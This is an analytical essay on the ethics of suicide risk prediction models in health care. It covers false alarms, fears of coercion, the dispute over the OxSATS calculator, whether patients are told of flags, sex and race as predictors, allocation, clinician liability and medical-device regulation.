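At the usual threshold, about 95 of every 100 flagged mental health visits are false alarms, so most of the consequences of flagging fall on people who would not have attempted suicide.

For *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* (2022), Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues interviewed 62 patients in three health systems. Kaiser Permanente Washington was testing flags in a mental health clinic. At HealthPartners, case managers were phoning people whose risk scores were in the top 2.5%. Kaiser Permanente Northwest was not yet using a model, so patients there answered hypothetical questions. Fifty of the 62 thought it acceptable for a health system to contact people at risk, and many took a call as a sign that somebody cared.

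Thirteen patients said, without being prompted, that they worried contact could cause anxiety or suicidal thoughts. A review of earlier studies found that talking about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts rather than increase them, and none of the patients in the two pilots reported getting worse. These findings are reassuring about asking people whether they have thought about suicide, but they are weaker evidence about flags. Neither pilot told patients that software had picked them out, and learning this may be more upsetting than being asked the question. Also, only 43% of the invited patients took part, and someone upset by a call might well refuse an interview about it.

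A flag can also outlast the crisis that caused it. The 2018 outpatient model looks back up to five years, so one attempt can keep raising a patient's score long after the patient has recovered. For *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice* (2022), Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues held ten focus groups with 40 clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital. Stigma, damage to the patient's trust and similar harms came up 15 times, in eight groups. One of the patients whom Yarborough and colleagues interviewed had applied for life insurance and feared that companies would use such information to reject applicants.

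The most serious fear is coercion. Thirteen of the 62 patients thought a flag could lead to forced or inappropriate treatment or to legal trouble, and only one of them had also raised the earlier worry. One patient's first thought was "what are you going to do to me?" Some patients had been through an involuntary hospital stay or a police check at home.

The clinicians' answers suggest this fear is reasonable. When Bentley and colleagues asked clinicians how they currently respond to patients at risk, they mentioned emergency evaluation or hospital admission 22 times, in nine groups, and a safety plan or another brief treatment only twice. In six groups, clinicians expected a prediction model to send more patients to emergency departments and psychiatric wards.

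Programmes that have published results have not reported a rise in psychiatric admissions. Flagged veterans had slightly fewer than the comparison group's trend would predict, and the Vanderbilt alert trial recorded none within 30 days. But most of the flagged veterans were already in care, and the Vanderbilt clinicians could dismiss the alert. Admissions might still rise at a hospital with more anxious staff.

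It is unclear whether admission itself does harm. Cockburn and Large write that it does not prevent suicide and may increase the risk. They cite a suicide rate of about 2,080 per 100,000 person-years among people discharged after an admission for suicidal thoughts or behaviour, roughly 200 times the general rate. They concede that nobody knows how much of this is due to the admission and how much to the kind of patient hospitals admit. The kind of patient could explain a good deal of it, since the outpatients whom the 2018 model flagged already had a rate of about 1,050. Fazel and colleagues reply that admission may prevent suicide in an acute crisis, but they cite no evidence for that either.

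Even if admission works, a flag is a poor reason to force it on someone. Smith (2022), in *Suicide Risk Assessments*, distinguishes weak paternalism, which overrides the choices of people who cannot decide for themselves, from strong paternalism, which overrides the choices of people who can. Smith argues that psychiatrists overestimate the evidence for the usual defence of detaining suicidal patients, which is that mental illness has taken away their ability to decide. Older studies found mental illness in 90% of people who died by suicide and later ones in about 60%, and the studies relied on interviews with people who had known the deceased. Many people with a mental illness can still make their own decisions.

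A risk score does not measure whether a patient can make decisions. At the death rate in the 2018 study, a hospital that detained every flagged patient would hold about 385 people for each one who would have died within 90 days. Smith goes further and argues that services should abandon standardised risk assessments altogether, because they amount to screening without regard for its ethics. The case against detaining people because of a score does not depend on Smith's conclusion.

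### Low scores and the dispute over OxSATS

Flagging can also harm people who aren't flagged, if staff assume they are safe or give their place in the queue to someone else. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, applied the first version of the veterans' model to five months of 2018. In an average month, 2,236 patients attempted or died by suicide, and the model flagged only 325 of them. In the 2018 outpatient study, an unflagged mental health visit still carried more than half the average risk of an attempt, so the absence of a flag should reassure a clinician very little.

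The fullest argument about low scores concerns OxSATS, the 11-item calculator that estimates the probability of suicide within 6 and 12 months for people who come to hospital after self-harm. Its developers used ordinary regression, not machine learning, on the records of 53,172 people in Sweden. Cockburn and Large invented eight patients, entered their details into the online calculator and considered how a clinician might react to each result.

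| Invented patient | Risk of suicide in 12 months | What Cockburn and Large fear |
|---|---|---|
| Girl of 13, distressed, missing school, no diagnosis | 0.0% | Staff think she needs no help |
| Woman of 34 with a personality disorder and worsening self-harm | 0.6% | Services use the score to turn her away |
| Man of 22 who hears voices, no diagnosis | 0.3% | Nobody notices an emerging schizophrenia |
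| Man of 54, separated from his family, newly diagnosed depression | 3.0% | Staff admit him when he doesn't need it |
| Man of 65 with bipolar disorder | 3.2% | He gets priority because of his age and sex |
| Woman of 25, otherwise identical to him | 0.9% | She loses priority for the same reason |
| Woman of 48 with depression and alcohol use disorder | 1.7% | The number itself upsets or misleads her |
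| Man of 45 with schizophrenia who has stopped his medication | 7.7% | Staff force treatment on him |

The second patient's 0.6% is easy to misread because it is below the median in the Swedish sample but about 65 times the world suicide rate.

Fazel and colleagues, all of whom helped to develop OxSATS, reply that clinicians should override the calculator when they know something it does not include, and that nobody should use a low score to justify withdrawing treatment. They also object that Cockburn and Large report a sensitivity of 43% but not the 82% that OxSATS achieved at its main cut-off.

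The higher sensitivity comes with more false positives. Cockburn and Large give an odds ratio of 5.36 at a threshold of 1% predicted risk. If the 82% sensitivity belongs to the same threshold, the specificity must be about 54%, so OxSATS would flag nearly half of the people who do not die by suicide. The positive likelihood ratio would be about 1.8, against 2.3 at the 2% threshold, where sensitivity is 43%. Both sides quote correct figures, but flagging nearly half of its patients would do little to help a hospital decide whom to prioritize.

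*The ethics of probabilistic suicide risk prediction models*, another reply, blames scarcity. It compares mental health care with organ transplants, where everyone on the waiting list would benefit but there are too few organs. On this view, leaving someone without care is unjust only if the place goes to a person with a weaker claim. Services would have to choose between patients even without a risk calculator, and refusing to assess the 22-year-old man because of his score would misuse the calculator.

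The comparison with a transplant list is right about scarcity but leaves out what gives someone a strong claim to care. People on a transplant list need the same thing, while patients at an emergency psychiatric service may need protection from suicide, treatment for psychosis or help with distress. A suicide score measures only the first of these needs. The misuse that Cockburn and Large describe follows from a suggestion they quote from the developers, that such tools could "act as a screen for more detailed assessment". A hospital that followed this suggestion could well skip the assessment that the 22-year-old man needs.

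In *Testing acceptability of suicide risk assessment tools using robust methods*, Ryland and Fazel criticise Cockburn and Large for both writing the invented cases and interpreting them. Researchers normally show such cases to working clinicians, ask for a risk rating, reveal the calculator's result and then ask whether it would change the patient's care. Clinicians in other studies were much more favourable. Of 60 clinicians in several countries who tried a similar calculator for people with severe mental illness, 82% found it practical and 89% would consider using it. In a study of OxSATS itself, 15 clinicians valued its simplicity and objectivity but worried about relying on it too much.

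This is a fair criticism of the method, but surveys of clinicians cannot settle the question either. They measure whether staff like a tool, whereas Cockburn and Large worry about what happens to patients with low scores. The concern about over-reliance is also very close to theirs.

Critics of OxSATS make several other sound points. The Swedish patients received normal care, which may have kept some of those with low scores alive, so their survival doesn't show that similar patients could do without it. The score also falls if a patient stops taking lithium, although trials show that lithium reduces suicide. Fazel and colleagues reply, correctly, that OxSATS is not a causal model, but this means patients cannot use it to work out what to change. Sweden's suicide rate in 2012 was nearly twice the UK's (11.1 against 6.2 per 100,000), so the percentages OxSATS gives are probably too high for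 British patients. Fazel and colleagues accept that the lack of testing in a new setting is a limitation.

A prediction can be accurate without a known mechanism, so critics are least convincing when they call comparing suicide with heart disease a category error because only heart attacks follow a known biological process. Their better objection is that suicide prevention still has no preventive treatment comparable to statins.

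### Whether patients should know about the score

In the two pilots that Yarborough and colleagues studied, clinicians were supposed to use the flag as an extra reason to ask about suicide, without telling patients about the model. Most of the patients therefore did not know that a model had identified them, and some could not remember any conversation about suicide risk. The veterans' programme does tell people that it has identified them as being at elevated risk.

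Most patients seem to accept scoring in principle. Of the 62 interviewed, 42 reacted positively, 12 were ambivalent and eight were opposed. In an earlier survey of 102 psychiatric inpatients, few objected or had privacy concerns. Yarborough and Stumbo's *A stakeholder-informed ethical framework to guide implementation of suicide risk prediction models* drew on four focus groups with 23 patients and relatives and a web survey of 1,357 respondents. Participants supported the use of their records but had reservations about how health systems would go about it. They were all concerned about privacy, and they wanted only clinicians they trusted to see the result.

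Clinicians are split on whether patients should see the flag. In the Massachusetts focus groups, clinicians said 21 times that patients should see it and 14 times that they should not, with each view raised in six of the ten groups. They more often favored giving access to everyone treating the patient (18 mentions in seven groups) than withholding it from some staff (seven mentions in four groups). Such broad access conflicts with the patients' wish to limit it to people they trust.

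Cockburn and Large give the best reasons for caution about sharing a number. The woman of 48 with a risk of 1.7% might take it as a fate she cannot change. She might think it low and feel that nobody believes her, or conclude that she has to raise her score to get help. They admit that these are guesses. The evidence on the other side is also thin. David Shulkin, who started the veterans' programme and has a stake in it, told Government Executive second-hand stories of veterans who were amazed at the timing of the call and asked how the caller had known.

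A health system can tell all its patients that software uses their records to look for suicide risk without revealing anything about any one person. This general notice lets people object and makes them less likely to learn of the scoring later and feel betrayed. Judging by the surveys, most patients would probably accept it. It is harder to decide whether to tell a patient that they were flagged, and a clinician who knows the patient is better placed to judge. Patients wanted to have such conversations with a mental health professional trained in suicide risk, preferably their own therapist.

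Broad acceptance does not mean that every patient consents, though. Eight of the 62 people (13%) were opposed, and a similar share of a system with a million patients would be about 130,000 people whose records the model uses against their wishes. Health systems could let them opt out. The argument against this is that health systems also have a duty to look for patients at risk. In *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, 73% of 40 clinicians and administrators at the same three health systems thought that a health system has a responsibility to monitor suicide risk with the records it holds.

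Consent matters more when the data leave the clinic. For the study of two jails, the ethics board let Comartin and colleagues use five years of insurance records without consent because it judged that the risk was minimal and that the study would otherwise be impracticable. That is reasonable for research on past bookings, in which nobody gets a flag. A model in actual use would bring a person's psychiatric history into a jail's booking area, where staff often have no clinical training. Few of the patients in the surveys would trust a jail officer with that history as they would a clinician.

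The VA has other tools that raise similar questions. One scans for signs of suicidal thinking in the notes of veterans being treated for post-traumatic stress disorder, and another identifies veterans who have both access to a gun and an active opioid use disorder. A patient who tells a therapist about a gun at home may not expect this information to put them on a list.

Cockburn and Large also say that patients tend to dislike risk tools, a claim Fazel and colleagues call unsupported. But *How is suicide risk assessed in healthcare settings in the UK* cites some supporting research, in which 44% of patients found risk assessments impersonal and 33% did not know that the clinician was using a tool. Those were ordinary assessments by staff, however, and the American patients were mostly positive about software that works in the background. Patients may dislike the form-filling rather than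 the prediction.

### Whether sex and race may be predictors

In May 2024 the Fuller Project, a non-profit newsroom that covers women's issues, published an investigation of the veterans' model. According to The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), the model's 61 variables included "divorced and male" and "widowed and male", which raised a veteran's score, but no such combination for women. Being a White man also raised the score. The model ignored violence by a partner and military sexual trauma, which about one in three women and one in 50 men report when VA staff ask them.

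Matthew Miller, VA's head of suicide prevention, said the developers had considered military sexual trauma but that it was not among the strongest predictors. Meredith Broussard, a researcher at New York University, replied that when an algorithm favours the majority and someone says "it's just math", the algorithm is most likely reproducing a systemic bias.

Among 100 patients, nine of them women, about three women and two men will have reported military sexual trauma. Most veterans who die by suicide are men without such a history, so a variable can matter a great deal for women and still add very little to the model's overall fit. The penalty in the VA's regression removes such variables. Under-reporting makes this worse, because only about a third of the women have reported such trauma, while anonymous surveys suggest that more than two-thirds of women veterans have experienced it.

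The department denied that the model prioritised men. A spokesperson told Government Executive that the model prioritised only those at highest risk, but confirmed that "being male does have a positive value" (*VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women*, 2024). The department also said it had tested the model for fairness across demographic groups. It refused to give The Markup data on the veterans it had flagged.

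Dent and colleagues provide a rough substitute. In their study of veterans in or just below the flagged group, 92.3% were male, so a little under 8% were women. Women are about 9% of the nine million veterans the VA serves, and they die by suicide less often than men, so the old model did not obviously exclude them. To show that it flagged the right women, the department would have to publish the share of women's suicides that the model caught.

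There is a sound argument for using sex as a predictor. Suppose that 30 in 100,000 men and 15 in 100,000 women die by suicide each year, that nine in ten patients are men, and that the men's and women's records are otherwise alike. A model without sex would estimate everyone's risk at 28.5 in 100,000. That is nearly twice the women's true risk, and the model would flag some women in place of men at greater risk.

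The choice of outcome matters at least as much as the choice of variables. The veterans' model predicts deaths, and people who die by suicide are more often male than those who survive an attempt. A model trained on attempts with the same variables would give women higher scores. Neither outcome is neutral, and developers have to choose one before they fit the model.

Critics also pointed to a 24% rise in the suicide rate among women veterans between 2020 and 2021, compared with 6% among men. The model's weights dated from 2017, so they could not reflect this rise. A one-year increase in a small group may be partly chance, but it is a good reason to refit and test a model regularly.

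Version 2.0 added military sexual trauma and partner violence and dropped race and ethnicity. Dropping race does not by itself make a model fair. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* (List, Palevsky and colleagues, 2023) describes two other VA models that never included race. One estimates risks for patients on opioids, and when VA staff tested it on 4.2 million people, its errors still differed by race. The other predicts death within a year and relies heavily on age, so it may underestimate the risk for Black veterans, who die younger on average.

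The same article describes how the VA checks the opioid model using data on patients' race, which the model itself leaves out. Without that data, nobody could have found the difference. This matters for suicide models because those that predict deaths have performed poorly for Black and American Indian patients, and an unmonitored model could continue to do so even after race is removed from its inputs.

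A model can also disproportionately flag a group for which it has no variable. Harris and colleagues found this for veterans with recent involvement in the criminal justice system, who made up 0.8% of patients but 11.8% of those flagged. The outcomes suggest that this was not discrimination, because the flags were slightly more accurate for this group. Within 30 days, 6.8% of its flagged members attempted or died by suicide, compared with 5.2% of all flagged veterans.

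Whether flagging a group more or less often is unfair to its members depends on what happens to them after a flag. The complaint that women were flagged too rarely rests on the assumption that a flag is a benefit. For patients who fear forced treatment, a flag is a burden, and people who have recently been in jail may have more reason than most to fear it.

### Fair prediction and fair allocation

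*The ethics of probabilistic suicide risk prediction models* uses a distinction between fair prediction and fair allocation that the philosopher and data scientist Fabian Beigang drew in 2022. A prediction is fair if it is accurate for everyone, while the fairness of allocating a scarce service depends on a principle for deciding who gets it. If older men do die by suicide more often than younger women, OxSATS is not biased when it gives the man of 65 a risk of 3.2% and the woman of 25 a risk of 0.9%, but whether he should be seen first depends on the principle used for allocation.

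*The ethics of probabilistic suicide risk prediction models* gives two reasons why the man perhaps should not get priority. Health services have neglected women's mental health, and giving women priority could help to correct that. Saving a younger person also preserves more years of life. For example, if the man has 20 years left and the woman 60, his expected loss is 3.2% of 20 years, or 0.64 years, and hers is 0.9% of 60, or 0.54. Counting years instead of lives reduces his expected loss from more than three times hers to about 1.2 times.

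The distinction between prediction and allocation answers Cockburn and Large's charge that the calculator itself is biased. The calculator's visible weights for age and sex are also easier to debate than a clinician's unspoken assumptions. But the distinction works best for a tool that only displays a probability. In the veterans' programme, prediction and allocation are a single step, because the software ranks everyone and the top 0.1% get the outreach. The people who set that rule are deciding who gets help, and they can't defend it by pointing to the accuracy of the ranking. They could, for instance, have set separate thresholds for different groups, an option the VA has considered for its opioid model.

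### Who is responsible after a flag

Liability was the concern clinicians raised most often in the focus groups that Bentley and colleagues ran, with 39 mentions across all ten groups. Many feared legal blame if they chose not to admit a patient with a high score who then attempted or died by suicide.

Such a case would be rare for any one clinician. At the death rates researchers measured after flagged visits, a therapist with one or two flags a week would have a patient die by suicide after a flagged visit once every five to ten years. But the record would then contain a warning that the therapist had seen and perhaps not acted on.

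Legal risk seems to weaken Fazel and colleagues' proposal that clinicians override bad predictions. A clinician takes much more personal legal risk by overriding a high score than by following it and admitting the patient. Clinicians would therefore tend to override predictions in favour of more intervention. Cockburn and Large expect risk scores to encourage defensive psychiatry, which they define as treatment that protects the clinician more than the patient.

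Courts in the United States generally judge malpractice by whether a clinician did what a competent colleague would have done, but there is hardly any accepted practice for responding to suicide flags. In the Kaiser Permanente Washington pilot, clinicians did not act on about nine in ten of the flags that the old rule would not have raised, so treating an ignored flag as negligence would have made most of them negligent.

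A health system can reduce this uncertainty by putting in writing what staff must do after a flag. If the rule is a phone call within a week, a clinician who makes and records the call has met it, even if the patient later dies. The clinicians in the focus groups wanted this kind of standard procedure (29 mentions in eight groups). They disagreed about whether the software should recommend specific treatments, with nine mentions against and seven in favour. Staff may then act mainly to fill in the record, as happened with the suicide risk checklist at the Australian health service Barwon Health.

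It is not always clear who should respond to a flag. A model that runs every month will identify people who have no appointment, and clinicians in four of the groups asked what they should do about a high score that arrives between visits. Responsibility then falls on the health system that chose to calculate the score. If it has no staff to follow up the results, it will know about a danger but have no means of responding.

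Clinicians also want to see which predictors raised a patient's score. This came up 49 times, in every group, and most of the mental health clinicians surveyed for *Machine Learning Algorithms in Suicide Prevention* (2020) wanted the same. A list of predictors lets a clinician spot an error, such as a wrong diagnosis code, and justify disregarding the flag. Bentley and colleagues warn that the list can also mislead. A doctor who mistakes a predictor for a cause might, for example, try to lower the risk by stopping a sedative prescription.

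In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision software from the definition of a medical device, provided that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely mainly on them. A regression model that shows which past attempt, diagnoses and prescriptions contributed to a patient's score has a stronger case for exemption than a neural network that gives a score without an explanation. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, decides how the exemption applies to software that produces only a risk score.

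The European Union's rules are stricter. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment above the lowest risk class, and higher still if a wrong decision could cause death or serious harm. Hospitals that build devices for their own use face lighter requirements. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight for AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body.

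Ryland and Fazel argue that most prediction tools can count as low-risk devices because they do not recommend a treatment. That argument would be weak under the European regulation, where a device's risk depends on the decision the software informs. A score that leads a clinician to send a suicidal patient home has informed a decision that could end in death, whether or not the software recommended discharge.
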